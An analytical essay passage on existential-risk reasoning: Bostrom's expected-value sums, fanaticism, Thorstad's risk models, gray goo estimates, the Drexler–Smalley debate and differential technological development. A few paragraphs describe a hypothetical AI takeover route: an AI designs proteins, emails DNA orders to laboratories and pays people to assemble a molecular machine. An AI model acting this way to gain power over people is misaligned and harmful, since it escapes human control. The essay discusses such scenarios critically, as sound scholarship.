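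Newberry later built on Matheny's estimate in *How cost effective are efforts to detect near Earth Objects*, sorting asteroids by diameter as a stand-in for mass, the best guide to how much damage they do. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill estimated in 2021 that the asteroid searches of the 1980s and 1990s had cost an expected fourteen cents per life saved.

### A billionth of one billionth of one percentage point

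The best-known calculation of this kind comes from Bostrom's 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. Bostrom estimated that a technologically mature civilisation could produce at least 10⁵⁴ years of simulated human life, or 10⁵² lives of a hundred years each. Even if this estimate had only a 1% chance of being right, he wrote, cutting existential risk by "one billionth of one billionth of one percentage point" would be worth a hundred billion times as much as a billion human lives.

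The multiplication is easy to check:

- Expected lives at stake: 10⁵² × 10⁻² = 10⁵⁰
- Reduction in risk: 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻⁹ × 10⁻² = 10⁻²⁰
- Expected lives saved: 10⁵⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10³⁰
- Bostrom's stated result: 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 10²⁰

The stated result is ten billion times smaller than the figures imply, as readers found in an online discussion called *Help me understand this expected value calculation*. One of them wondered whether Bostrom had meant the old British billion, a million million. The figures still wouldn't match, because the expected gain would then be 10²⁴ lives and the stated result 10²⁶, a hundred times too large.

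The slip doesn't weaken Bostrom's conclusion, since the correct number favours it even more. But it is odd for an argument to contain an error of ten billion that makes no practical difference. In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in a passage reproduced in *How big is the cosmic endowment*, Bostrom raised the number of possible lives to at least 10⁵⁸, a million times the earlier figure, and that made no practical difference either. A critic quoted in Slate Star Codex's *Stop Adding Zeroes* (2015) complained that such sums give "a false sense of statistical precision" to what are only beliefs. The complaint applies with most force to the reduction in risk. Bostrom derived the number of lives from physics and engineering, but he chose 10⁻²⁰ for illustration, and nobody can tell whether a particular grant reduces existential risk by 10⁻¹⁰ or 10⁻³⁰, or increases it. (The estimates of total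 risk are largely personal judgements too.)

### Tiny chances of enormous gains

The same arithmetic can lead to absurd choices, and Bostrom wrote one of the standard illustrations. Bostrom (2009), in *Pascal’s mugging*, took the name from the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky and imagined the philosopher Blaise Pascal meeting an unarmed mugger in a dark alley. The mugger offers a deal. If Pascal hands over his wallet, the mugger will use magic to give him 1,000 quadrillion extra days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that this is true is one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in his wallet are worth one happy day to him, so the expected gain is

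(10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶) − 1 = 100 − 1 = 99 happy days

Pascal finds no flaw in the mathematics and gives up the wallet. If he had been more sceptical, the mugger could have promised more. Philosophers call the willingness to accept such gambles fanaticism, meaning that for any sure benefit and any probability above zero, some prize is large enough to make the gamble the better choice.

In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again*, the mugger asks a descendant of Pascal for a pint of beer and relies on plausible facts about the long-term future instead of magic. Everyday actions have some tiny chance of affecting humanity's fate. If 10⁵² lives are at stake and buying the pint has a net chance of one in 10⁴⁰ of saving them, buying it saves a trillion lives in expectation.

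One solution is to put a ceiling on value, so that beyond some point extra happy lives add almost nothing. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), by William MacAskill and Guive Assadi, makes this attractive with an example in which a hundred billion people live in freedom and peace, all wonderfully happy. Hardly anyone would trade that for a 99.9% risk of painless extinction and a 0.1% chance of something even better. But a ceiling also has odd consequences. If it applies to the total value of the universe, then how much good a person can do today depends on how close that total already is to the ceiling, and therefore on how happy the ancient Egyptians were or whether distant aliens are thriving.

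Hayden Wilkinson, in *In Defense of Fanaticism* (2022), argued that the alternatives to fanaticism are worse. Most people offered a certain benefit would accept a 1% cut in their chance of getting it if the prize became, say, ten times as large. They should then accept the same trade repeatedly. After about 2,300 trades, the chance of winning is below one in ten billion, and the prize is 10²³⁰⁰ times the original benefit. If each gamble is better than the one before, and "better than" carries along the chain, the last gamble beats the certain benefit. Anyone who rejects that conclusion has to deny that "better than" carries along the chain, or name a step at which a tiny loss of probability outweighs any possible gain. This is a strong argument against treating fanaticism as a simple mistake, but it doesn't show that anyone should trust their estimate of a probability like 10⁻²⁰, which is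 the more pressing difficulty with Bostrom's calculation.

Bostrom's other defence doesn't rely on tiny probabilities. He has argued that even a 1% risk of existential disaster would deserve serious attention because so much is at stake. With about eight billion people alive, a 1% chance of killing everyone means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the toll of the Second World War, without counting future people. Someone needn't be a fanatic or a total utilitarian to worry about that. It is enough to justify studying the risks and paying for reasonable precautions, but not enough to put them ahead of everything else. Whether they deserve that priority depends on how much of the risk people can remove and how long humanity would last if it survived.

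### If the danger never passes

Bostrom's ten-million-year comparison takes it for granted that a humanity which escapes disaster now will go on to enjoy a very long future. The philosopher David Thorstad questioned this in *High risk, low reward*, using a simple model that he credits to Toby Ord. Let v be the value of a century of human life and r the chance of extinction in each century. The expected value of the future is then

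V = v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + v(1 − r)³ + … = v(1 − r) ÷ r

If r is 20%, the whole future is worth only four centuries like this one. If r is 0.1%, it is worth 999. Now suppose that people can cut the risk in this century by a fraction f, leaving later risks unchanged. They add f × r to the chance of getting through the century. The value waiting for them if they do, counting this century, is v ÷ r. The action is therefore worth

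(f × r) × (v ÷ r) = f × v

The value of halving this century's risk does not depend on how high the risk is. Halving it from 20% to 10% adds ten percentage points to the chance of survival, and survival gives access to an expected five centuries, so the reduction is worth half a century. Halving it from 2% to 1% adds only one percentage point, but survival then gives access to an expected fifty centuries, so the reduction is also worth half a century. On Bostrom's assumptions, a reduction of ten percentage points would have been worth a hundred million years.

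Contrary to what people usually think, high estimates of risk do not strengthen the case for reducing it here, and they weaken it if later centuries are better than this one. The table gives Thorstad's results for an action that removes a tenth of this century's risk, when the value of each century grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed or to the square of that number.

| Risk per century | Linear growth | Quadratic growth |
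|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5v | 4.5v |
| 2% | 5v | 495v |
| 0.2% | 50v | 49,950v |
| 0.02% | 500v | about 5,000,000v |

Even lowering the risk in every future century by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, would be worth only five-ninths of a century.

*Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (Thorstad, 2023) applied similar reasoning to published estimates. Bostrom's 2013 paper includes a modest case in which a billion people live on Earth for a billion years, giving 10¹⁶ lives, so cutting risk by one-millionth of a percentage point saves an expected 100 million of them. The arithmetic is correct, but for humanity to have even a one in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, the risk in each century has to be below about two in a million. If this century's risk is 15 or 20%, as some researchers estimate, it would have to fall by a factor of around a hundred thousand and stay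 there.

Thorstad also reworked a 2017 estimate by Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie, who had considered spending $250 billion to reduce the risk of a biological catastrophe by 1%. On one of their three models, this would save a life-year for between $18 and $50. Adding a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes raises the cost to between $7,100 and $20,000, because humanity could survive a pandemic and still go extinct in some other way. If the spending reduces the biological risk in this century alone, the cost is between $35,000 and $100,000. Thorstad's benchmark for good global health charities is about $100. The same 20% risk per century raises the cost of Matheny's asteroid defence from $2.50 per life-year to about $8,000, which is cheap by the standards of American medicine but expensive compared with bed nets.

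The usual reply is that the danger will pass. Carl Sagan imagined technological civilisations going through a "time of perils", in which they gain the power to destroy themselves before they learn to control it, and Ord and others think humanity is in one now. The reply works mathematically if the danger is brief. If risk is 20% this century and 0.01% in every later century, surviving this one gives humanity an expected 10,000 more, and halving this century's risk is worth 1,000 centuries, rather than the half a century it would be worth if risk stayed at 20%. With ten perilous centuries in all, the figure drops to about 135, and with twenty it drops to about 15. Thorstad doubts that there is good evidence for such a sharp and permanent fall in risk. The first researchers had a reason to expect one, since many hoped that space settlement or a friendly superintelligence would make civilisation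 almost indestructible. Anyone who finds those hopes far-fetched should also doubt that reducing existential risk has astronomical value.

### How long an effect lasts

Christian Tarsney made the same uncertainty part of the calculation in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*. He considers an action that moves the world into a better state, such as one in which humanity survives, and asks how long the world will stay different because of it. Later events can cancel the difference. A second disaster may kill the people whom the action saved, for example, or another intelligent species may take humanity's place in a world where nobody saved it. If such events occur at a constant rate of r a year, the share of the effect that remains after t years is about

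e^(−rt)

At a rate of one in a thousand a year, about 37% of the effect remains after a thousand years and almost nothing after ten thousand. At one in a million, 99% remains after ten thousand years.

Nobody knows the rate, so Tarsney averages over the possibilities, which strengthens the case for reducing existential risk. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a person is 99% sure the rate is one in a thousand, so that effects last a thousand years on average, and gives a 1% chance to one in a million, so that they last a million. The expected duration is 0.99 × 1,000 + 0.01 × 1,000,000 = 10,990 years, and more than nine-tenths of it comes from the possibility the person thinks unlikely. The same averaging weakens Thorstad's result, since a modest chance that risk will soon fall can add more to the expected value than a much larger chance that it won't. If civilisation also spreads through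 space, the value at stake grows with time, and the unlikely possibility makes up an even larger share of the expected value.

Tarsney concludes that the case for putting the far future first looks robust for someone who simply maximises expected value. But on some reasonable starting beliefs, the case depends on minuscule probabilities of astronomical payoffs, so that person would have to accept fanaticism.

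### Is survival enough?

Thorstad and Tarsney ask whether reducing existential risk is worth as much as Bostrom thought. Recent critics of Maxipok agree that the far future matters most but deny that avoiding disaster is the only good way to improve it. MacAskill (2025) argued in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival* that even if humanity survives, it will probably get only a small fraction of the value it could have had. *Beyond Existential Risk* uses this claim to argue directly against Maxipok.

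MacAskill and Assadi imagine that small terrorist groups have gained weapons able to kill everyone. A strong world government would cut the risk of extinction this century from 1% to zero. It would also make society permanently more authoritarian and less diverse, and so reduce the value of the future by 5%. If a free future is worth 100 units, the expected values are

- without the world government: 0.99 × 100 = 99
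- with the world government: 1.00 × 95 = 95

A follower of Maxipok chooses the world government because a loss of 5% is too small to be an existential disaster, but someone who maximises expected value does not choose it.

Bostrom wrote that the idea of existential risk is most useful when likely futures are either very good or very bad, with few in between. He thought this might be roughly true, because extinction is all or nothing and many reasonably good civilisations might gradually approach the best one. If so, reaching a very good future would matter far more than anything else.

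MacAskill and Assadi doubt it. A dictator with permanent power might learn what is good and not care, or avoid learning it. Different groups might also divide up the galaxies, some using their share well and others badly, and the future could then have any value between the extremes. They also don't accept that only extinction would have lasting effects. They think that advanced AI could enforce a constitution indefinitely, by copying itself and checking each copy against the original, and that whoever settles a star system first might be able to hold it permanently. They think some such arrangement is at least as likely to become permanent this century as humanity is to go extinct. This forecast concerns machines and institutions that don't yet exist, and it is as hard to test as any of Bostrom's.

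The version of Maxipok they argue against may also be stricter than the rule Bostrom proposed. It holds that in the most important decisions, any action that is nearly the best overall must also be close to the best at reducing existential risk. A commenter on *Against Maxipok*, a forum post about the paper, doubted that Bostrom would have endorsed this, and added that finding some better actions is not enough to discard a rule of thumb, because people also need a practical way of recognising them. The old rule still seems adequate for asteroid defence, since using a telescope to help prevent an impact hardly changes how people govern themselves. It is least reliable for measures that could themselves shape the future they are meant to protect. Bostrom's 2002 paper discusses two such measures. It finds a strong initial case for developing surveillance technology and accepts the use of force,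 as a last resort, against states that refuse regulation.

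## From what physics allows to what will be built

When Bostrom accepted the use of force against states that refuse regulation, he used the assembler as his example. An assembler is a machine that could build a wide range of objects with atomic precision from a design, simple chemicals and energy. Nobody had built one by 2002. The idea came from the engineer K. Eric Drexler, who described assemblers for the general public in *Engines of Creation* (1986) and worked through the physics in *Nanosystems* (1992). Drexler had also developed a method for studying machines that don't exist yet.

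### Exploratory engineering

Drexler called the method exploratory engineering, or theoretical applied science. He described its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", as quoted in the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *My Critique Of Drexler*, and contrasted this with the time-bound results of people's choices. Chris Phoenix, a nanotechnology researcher who later wrote with Drexler, described the method in an article for Nanotechnology Now as a bridge between scientists, who test theories, and engineers, who build with the theories that have survived.

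The exploratory engineer starts from undisputed physical theory and sketches a machine in just enough detail to calculate how it would perform. The calculation uses pessimistic assumptions about friction, heat, errors and damage. If the machine still works, a machine at least that good is possible. One workable design is therefore enough to establish a lower bound on what technology could achieve.

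The standard example is the Russian rocket theorist Konstantin Tsiolkovsky. A book review on the Fourmilab website recounts that he had shown by 1903 that a multistage rocket burning liquid hydrogen and oxygen could reach orbit, although he had no idea how to build the engines, fuel tanks or guidance system. He could not have said when anyone would build one or what it would cost. The first satellite reached orbit 54 years later.

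Drexler's calculations have the same form. One of his designs is a robot arm of about four million atoms, not counting its base, power supply and controls. Its tip moves at one centimetre a second, which is slow, but it only has to travel about ten nanometres (ten billionths of a metre) to place a molecule:

10⁻² metres per second ÷ 10⁻⁸ metres = 10⁶ operations per second

An arm moving one centimetre at the same speed would complete one operation a second. Small machines are therefore very productive for their weight, and Drexler calculated that a molecular factory could make products equal to its own mass in about 1,000 seconds. Since the products could include more factories, output could grow exponentially.

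None of this gives a date, a price or a route. Two chapters at the end of *Nanosystems* do discuss routes, working backwards from the finished factory to simpler machines that might build it, but the argument for feasibility doesn't depend on them. Elsewhere, Drexler described the development of assemblers as inevitable and argued that, in a competitive world, failing to develop them would amount to unilateral disarmament. Those are forecasts about what governments and companies will do, which calculations about robot arms can't support.

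### How fast could machines eat the biosphere?

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler also warned that tough, omnivorous artificial "bacteria" could spread like pollen and "reduce the biosphere to dust in a matter of days", a scenario that became known as gray goo. For years nobody checked the figure of a few days. After Joy's article made the danger famous, Robert Freitas, who worked at the nanotechnology company Zyvex, made the first systematic attempt to check it in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations* (2000). He preferred to call the scenario "global ecophagy", the eating of the environment.

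Freitas first estimated how much material the machines could use. Living things contain about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon, which is 23% of their weight, so the total biomass is about 5 × 10¹⁵ kilograms. If the machines are made mostly of carbon, they can weigh at most about 1.2 × 10¹⁵ kilograms in total. The smallest plausible machine would have two of Drexler's arms, a simple computer and about 70 million atoms, and would weigh 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸ kilograms. If each arm placed a million atoms a second, building a copy would take at least 35 seconds, though Freitas allowed about 100 seconds.

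If every finished part goes to work at once, the mass of machines grows as

M = M₀ × e^(t/τ)

where M₀ is the starting mass and τ is the replication time. The time to reach the maximum from a single machine is therefore

t = τ × ln(M ÷ M₀) = 100 × ln(1.2 × 10¹⁵ ÷ 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁸) ≈ 7,600 seconds

or a little over two hours. The machines also have to spread. Drifting on the wind at ten metres a second from a single release, they would need about a month to cover the Earth, but an attacker who released them at a million evenly spaced sites could cut this to 40 minutes. A shortage of sulphur might slow the copying of some designs by a factor of up to 41, although a better design could avoid much of that. So far, then, Drexler's "days" looks cautious.

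The more serious limit is heat. Drexler had estimated that building a kilogram of carbon-rich product would give off about 100 megajoules, and Freitas multiplied this by the whole biomass to get 5 × 10²³ joules for the final round of copying. The Earth can only lose extra heat by getting warmer. On Freitas's simplified model it radiates 2.8 × 10⁷ × T⁴ watts at a temperature of T kelvin and absorbs 1.75 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight. The two balance at 281 K. Four degrees higher, the planet sheds a surplus of

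2.8 × 10⁷ × 285⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷ ≈ 10¹⁶ watts

and getting rid of the machines' heat at that rate takes

5 × 10²³ ÷ 10¹⁶ = 5 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 20 months

Machines that copied themselves faster would make the planet hotter, and above 373 K they would boil the organisms they were consuming. The table gives Freitas's minimum times for the last round of copying at two levels of efficiency. He knew of no design that could approach the higher level.

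| Average surface temperature | 100 MJ per kilogram | 0.1 MJ per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 285 K (12 °C) | 20 months | 14 hours |
| 300 K (27 °C) | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 373 K (100 °C) | 12 days | 17 minutes |

Freitas concluded that a fast attack would give off enough heat to be detected while there was still time to respond. A slow one would have to eat between 0.4% and 10% of the world's biomass each year to outpace regrowth, and regular sampling of soil and water could detect it.

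The 20-month estimate is too high, however, because two of the paper's figures conflict. Freitas also calculated that burning the entire biosphere would release only about 10²³ joules, a fifth of the heat he assumed. At 100 megajoules per kilogram, that is enough to build 10¹⁵ kilograms of machines, which is close to the limit set by the carbon supply. Dividing 10²³ joules by the same 10¹⁶ watts gives about four months of unmistakable heating, so people would still have a warning, but a much shorter one. The machines could also run on sunlight, but that would add little to the signal because sunlight warms the Earth anyway.

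Other versions of the scenario leave less time. Freitas imagined "gray dust", tiny machines that float in the air, take their carbon from carbon dioxide and run on sunlight until they block it out. With a replication time of 2,750 seconds, the interval between dimming the sun by 1%, which instruments could detect, and blocking it completely is

2,750 × ln(100) ≈ 12,700 seconds, or about three and a half hours

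Freitas proposed a defence in which a fleet of flying nanorobots would drag a fine net through the whole atmosphere. One pass would take 24 hours, although he thought other designs could filter the air within minutes. Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, thanked Freitas for bringing numbers to a debate that had mostly dealt in generalities, but raised several concerns. In a second post two days later, Finney questioned whether anyone could build a working replicator from only carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen, as gray dust requires, since most sizeable designs also used heavier elements.

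The hardest case is a deliberate attack, in which machines could multiply quietly, stop copying themselves and then all start destroying living tissue at once. As a defence, Freitas proposed checking every plant, animal and fungal cell on Earth about once a year, which would take 10²¹ monitoring robots. Together, the robots would fill only 1,000 cubic metres and use about 10 gigawatts of power. But the defenders would need nanotechnology as advanced as the attacker's, and they would need to have deployed it before the attack. Freitas showed that a defence is physically possible, but not that anyone would build it in time.

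### Smalley's objections

Richard Smalley, who shared the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon, thought Drexler's machines broke the rules of chemistry. In a 2001 article he gave two reasons. To control a reaction, an assembler would have to hold every atom involved, and there is no room for that many "fingers" at that scale. The fingers would also be made of atoms, so the atom being moved might stick to them. Baum (2003), in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*, introduced four letters in which the two men debated the question.

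Drexler replied that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would bring whole reactive molecules together in the right position, and each molecule's existing bonds would hold its atoms in place. Enzymes and ribosomes, which are molecular machines in living cells, build precise structures without fingers.

Smalley used the comparison against Drexler. Enzymes work in water, he said, and can't make steel, copper or a silicon crystal. A water-based assembler would have many of the weaknesses of a living thing, and a dry one would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries". Drexler answered that his factories would contain no enzymes or living cells. Conveyors and positioning devices would do what water does in a cell, and he calculated that, with well-chosen molecules, they could carry out about a million reactions a second as reliably as a computer performs switching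 operations. Smalley agreed that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He suspected that the reactions that worked reliably would make "a very, very short list".

A short list would be enough for Drexler if it included every reaction needed to build the factory. But neither man could produce that list, and in this respect Drexler's case differs from Tsiolkovsky's. Tsiolkovsky relied on the laws of motion and on measured values for the energy released by burning fuel. Drexler relied on standard physics too, but he also needed particular reactions that nobody had carried out in the way he described. His calculations made those reactions plausible but didn't show that they would work.

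Both men also had reasons to care about the outcome. Smalley had spent a decade campaigning for a national nanotechnology programme and feared that talk of doomsday would reduce public support for it. Drexler chaired the Foresight Institute, which existed to prepare society for the machines he was defending. In *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, Freitas and Merkle (2004) quoted Smalley's claim that self-replicating mechanical nanobots were "simply not possible" alongside his remark from a year earlier that scientists who call something impossible are probably wrong.

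The physicist Richard Jones took a position between the two in *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*. Living cells make molecules with great precision, process information and convert energy, so advanced nanotechnology of some kind is clearly possible. But cells work on different principles from Drexler's scaled-down gears and conveyors, so they don't show whether his design would work. If Jones is right, the first machines of this kind may be more like bacteria, with similar limits on what they can eat and where they can live, which would make them much less hardy than the machines Freitas assumed in his calculations.

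### Gray goo without an accident

By 2004 Drexler himself was trying to turn attention away from gray goo. Phoenix and Drexler's paper *Safe Exponential Manufacturing* argued that molecular manufacturing doesn't need self-replicating machines that move around freely and gather their own supplies. A stationary desktop factory could make the parts for another factory while depending on outside supplies and instructions, and nothing in it could survive in the wild. In *You have been 'grey gooed'* (2004), Drexler wrote that systems without self-replication were simpler and more efficient, and complained that fear of runaway machines had distracted people from strategic competition. A runaway replicator remained possible in theory, but someone would have to design it on purpose.

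Bostrom had already reached a similar view in 2002. He wrote that engineers could prevent an accident by avoiding self-replication, keeping the machines in sealed containers, making them depend on a chemical that doesn't occur in nature, or designing them so that almost any mutation would stop them working. He therefore ranked deliberate misuse well above accidents, and first among all the causes of sudden extinction. But he doubted that people would always take these precautions. Countries could use nuclear technology only for power stations, yet the United States and the Soviet Union built enormous arsenals and kept them on alert. An army might even want a weapon that could get out of control, because that would make its threats more frightening.

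The 2004 paper answered the accident scenario well, but not Bostrom's main worries. A factory that makes factories would still let a country multiply its weapons very quickly. Bostrom described two kinds of instability that might follow: each side might have to keep arming because the other was, and each might gain by striking first in a crisis.

The Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering's *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies* (2004) called for urgent research on the health and environmental effects of nanoparticles, the tiny grains that manufacturers were already putting into products, and recommended rules to limit people's exposure to them. It treated self-replicating machines as too remote to concern regulators. That was reasonable advice for a regulator in 2004, but it did not refute Drexler, who had never said when the machines would arrive.

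Nobody has built a general-purpose assembler, and no experiment has settled the argument between Drexler and Smalley, more than twenty years after their exchange ended. Open Philanthropy's *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015) found little consensus on whether the technology was feasible, or on how and when it might be developed. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, judges that the risks could be significant but ranks them below its top priorities, partly because so little money is going into development. According to *A Comprehensive Analysis of the Future of Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2024), the field is still at an early stage and lacks a unified discipline, and older speculative papers dominate its literature.

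### Superintelligence without a physical model

The early argument about superintelligence had no counterpart to *Nanosystems*. In Bostrom's 2002 story, a machine turns the solar system into a calculator because its programmers mistook a subgoal for the final goal. He wrote that the disaster follows "assuming its enormous intellectual advantage gives it the power". The paper doesn't calculate how much power a given level of intelligence would provide, or how long the machine's rise would take. The closest it comes to a mechanism is a feedback loop in which a mind running on a computer improves itself, and the smarter version is better at making the next improvement. The mathematician I. J. Good had described the same loop in 1965 and called it an intelligence explosion.

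Eliezer Yudkowsky developed the argument at length in a chapter of *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008). He spent much of the chapter warning readers against imagining an AI as a kind of person, since human minds are a tiny fraction of possible minds. He also argued that an AI could fail without any malice in its design. In one story, researchers train a neural network to recognise camouflaged tanks, but their photographs of tanks were all taken on cloudy days, and the network learns to recognise clouds. The story may be a legend, but a system can do well in training by learning something other than what its makers intended.

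For the speed of the process, Yudkowsky used an analogy with the first nuclear reactor. What matters in a chain reaction is k, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might have a similar threshold. If each improvement leads to 0.9994 further improvements on average, the total is

1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.9994) ≈ 1,667

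and then progress stops. If each leads to 1.0006, the total has no limit. A very small change in the technology could therefore make the difference between a modest gain and an explosion. The physicist Enrico Fermi, though, could measure k in the laboratory as his team built the reactor, and knew roughly when it would pass one. Nobody in 2008 could measure it for AI, or even say what counted as one improvement.

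Yudkowsky's account of how an AI might gain physical power drew on nanotechnology. In his scenario, the AI learns to design proteins for particular jobs, emails the DNA sequences to commercial laboratories, and persuades or pays someone to mix the vials that arrive by post. The mixture forms a primitive molecular machine, which builds better ones. A sceptic about Drexler's machines can therefore reject this route, but an AI could also gain power through money, weapons or persuasion.

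In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad disputed the idea that a feedback loop of self-improvement will make AI more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpasses people. He argued that this surprising claim needs strong evidence, and that most of the evidence is against it. Ideas get harder to find. Doubling the number of transistors on a chip, for example, now takes about 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. One slow step, such as building chip factories, can hold up everything else. And the ratings of chess programs have risen roughly in a straight line even though computing power has grown exponentially.

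The chess example is weaker than it looks. Chess ratings are on a logarithmic scale, on which every 400 points multiplies a player's expected odds against a given opponent by ten, so a straight line on that scale is exponential growth in the odds. The point about ideas is stronger, but a simple model suggests it may not be decisive. Let S be the quality of AI software, R the amount of research and β a measure of how quickly ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of S is then proportional to

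R ÷ S^β

When people do the research, R grows slowly and progress tends to slow as S rises. If AI does the research, R may grow in proportion to S, making the growth rate proportional to S^(1 − β). Software four times as good then improves twice as fast if β is 0.5, but only a quarter as fast if β is 2. Progress can accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as β is below one. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that the available evidence makes this fairly likely for AI software. Thorstad's point about bottlenecks still applies, because researchers also need chips for their experiments, which the model leaves out.

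By late 2026 the superintelligence forecast has fared better than the assembler forecast. Hundreds of millions of people use general-purpose AI systems, and AI companies use them to write software and to help with AI research, so the first part of the feedback loop is in place. No AI system has seized the kind of power Bostrom described, and economists still disagree about β. One step of Yudkowsky's scenario partly happened in 2020, when a specialised program, AlphaFold 2, learned to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately. Unexpectedly, this did not require superintelligence, and it has not led to an assembler. Detailed calculations of what physics allows were a poor guide to what would come first, since they concerned assemblers, which stalled, while the case for superintelligence was made almost entirely in words.

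### Does everything possible get built?

To forecast that a possible machine would be built, the early researchers needed an assumption about society. Bostrom later stated one explicitly and called it the technological completion conjecture: if technological development doesn't stop, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that is possible. The reasoning is that many countries and companies are looking for useful inventions, so if one abandons an invention, another may pursue it. The conjecture is hard to test because it gives no dates, so an invention that nobody has made yet could still come later.

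It also supports Bostrom's case against relying on bans. He pointed out that a leaky ban can work well against some dangers. If a treaty stops 95% of the production of ozone-destroying chemicals, it prevents most of the damage. A ban on machines that could destroy the biosphere has to work every time. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 laboratories could each break the ban and that each has a 1% chance of doing so in any year. The chance that nobody breaks it is

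- over one year: 0.99²⁰ ≈ 82%
- over twenty years: 0.99⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 2%

A ban like this only delays the technology. Bostrom thought the delay was worthwhile, and he proposed strict but temporary regulation of assemblers, with thorough monitoring, until defences were ready.

Freitas and Merkle went further, arguing in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* that attempts to block nanotechnology would make the world more dangerous, because they would fail and mainly hold back responsible groups working on defences. This assumes careless groups could make progress without the responsible ones, which seems doubtful for a technology that nobody yet knows how to build. Joy's article had also objected to the defences, warning that a shield of nanomachines might develop something like an autoimmune disease and attack the biosphere. Although Freitas opposed blocking nanotechnology as a whole, his own paper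 recommended an immediate international moratorium on building artificial replicators that forage for themselves, while allowing computer simulations of them to continue.

Cremer and Kemp see technological determinism in this literature, the belief that technology advances along a fixed path whatever people decide. In *Democratising Risk* they say that its main texts treat dangerous inventions as if they arrived from outside society, and so pay little attention to who builds them and why. They also discuss a subtler version called military-economic adaptationism, the view that competition between states ensures that someone will build any technology that gives a large strategic advantage. They find it ironic that longtermists fear a future in which humanity has lost its freedom to choose, because if people can't avoid building dangerous machines, they have already lost much of that freedom.

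Cremer and Kemp's main counterexample is weather modification. During the Vietnam War, the United States tried to lengthen the monsoon to disrupt enemy supply lines. A 1976 convention then banned the hostile use of such techniques, and Cremer and Kemp say that it seems to have curtailed further research. They also give examples of technologies that took an indirect path. People used glass and steam engines in ceremonies for centuries before using them for practical purposes. Water mills were cheaper than coal-fired engines, but early factory owners chose engines because they could put them in towns full of poor workers.

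These examples count against the idea that the best technology always wins quickly. They are weaker evidence against the completion conjecture, which is about the long run, since people did eventually build working steam engines. The weather treaty is a real case of military restraint, but restraint was easy because rainmaking was never a decisive weapon, the treaty allows peaceful uses, and a state that broke it would not destroy the world.

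Bostrom's determinism in 2002 is also debatable. His doubts about bans applied to a world with many independent powers and limited surveillance. In his proposal for assemblers, he assumed that a coalition could hold the technology back for a while. In the same paper, he listed permanent stagnation as a risk and wrote that progress "may not be as inevitable as it appears to us". Cremer and Kemp have a stronger case when they criticize the paper's emphasis, because it covers how to steer dangerous inventions far more than how people might decide to do without them.

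### Choosing what comes first

Differential technological development, Bostrom's policy of slowing dangerous inventions and speeding up protective ones, is a compromise between banning technology and leaving its development unrestricted. It relies on people being able to change when a technology arrives, even if they can't prevent it. The policy matters most where attack is easier than defence. Bostrom thought that a destructive nanomachine would be considerably easier to develop than a worldwide defence against it, so there would probably be a dangerous period before the defence was ready.

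He applied the policy to superintelligence and nanotechnology in 2002, and concluded that superintelligence should come first. Humanity would have to face its dangers eventually, and a superintelligence could speed up work on defences and so shorten the period in which nanomachines could do the most harm. Developing nanotechnology first would do little to make superintelligence safer. But he allowed that nanotechnology might need to come first if it was important for the first superintelligence to be a copied human mind, because nanotechnology would make the copying much easier.

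Cremer and Kemp distrust this kind of judgement. They ask how anyone can tell, years or decades ahead, which of several technologies that don't exist yet will be safer. They also doubt that adjusting the speed of many connected technologies around the world would be any easier than banning the worst ones. Two of Bostrom's own examples support them. His paper describes superintelligence both as a way to destroy humanity and as a protection especially worth promoting. He also cites Australian researchers who were trying to make a contraceptive virus to control mice and accidentally produced a strain of mousepox that killed every unvaccinated mouse and half of the vaccinated ones. Someone sorting research projects in advance would probably have classed theirs as harmless.

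In 2022 Jonas Sandbrink and colleagues, including Allan Dafoe and Anders Sandberg, offered a more modest version of the policy. They divided protective technologies into three kinds. Safety technologies make a risky technology less likely to go wrong, defensive technologies reduce the harm it does, and substitutes provide the same benefits with less risk. Their model was clean energy, where governments have paid for wind and solar power to displace coal. They conceded that the policy requires people to foresee a technology's effects and influence its timing, but argued that both are sometimes possible. The policy can also help when a harmful technology is already in wide use.

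That answers part of the objection, because nobody needs a forecast to know that better masks and air filters would help against many new airborne diseases. Those devices work the same way whatever the germ. The clean-energy example is less helpful to Bostrom, because governments subsidised solar panels after decades of evidence about coal, whereas he wanted people to act before a danger had appeared. Sandbrink and colleagues also don't need to choose between their policy and a ban, since delaying a risky technology is part of what they recommend.

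A more recent case suggests that restraint is possible at an early stage. Mirror bacteria would be living cells built from mirror images of natural molecules, and immune systems might fail to recognise them. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that such organisms could spread through the environment and kill people, animals and plants on a vast scale. The scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, called for a halt to research aimed at creating them. The threat resembles gray goo in some ways, and they acted before anyone had demonstrated it. However, they believed that mirror bacteria were at least a decade away, and no large industry depended on making them. Bostrom's warning was about technologies with great commercial value, and restraint is much harder once companies have begun to profit.

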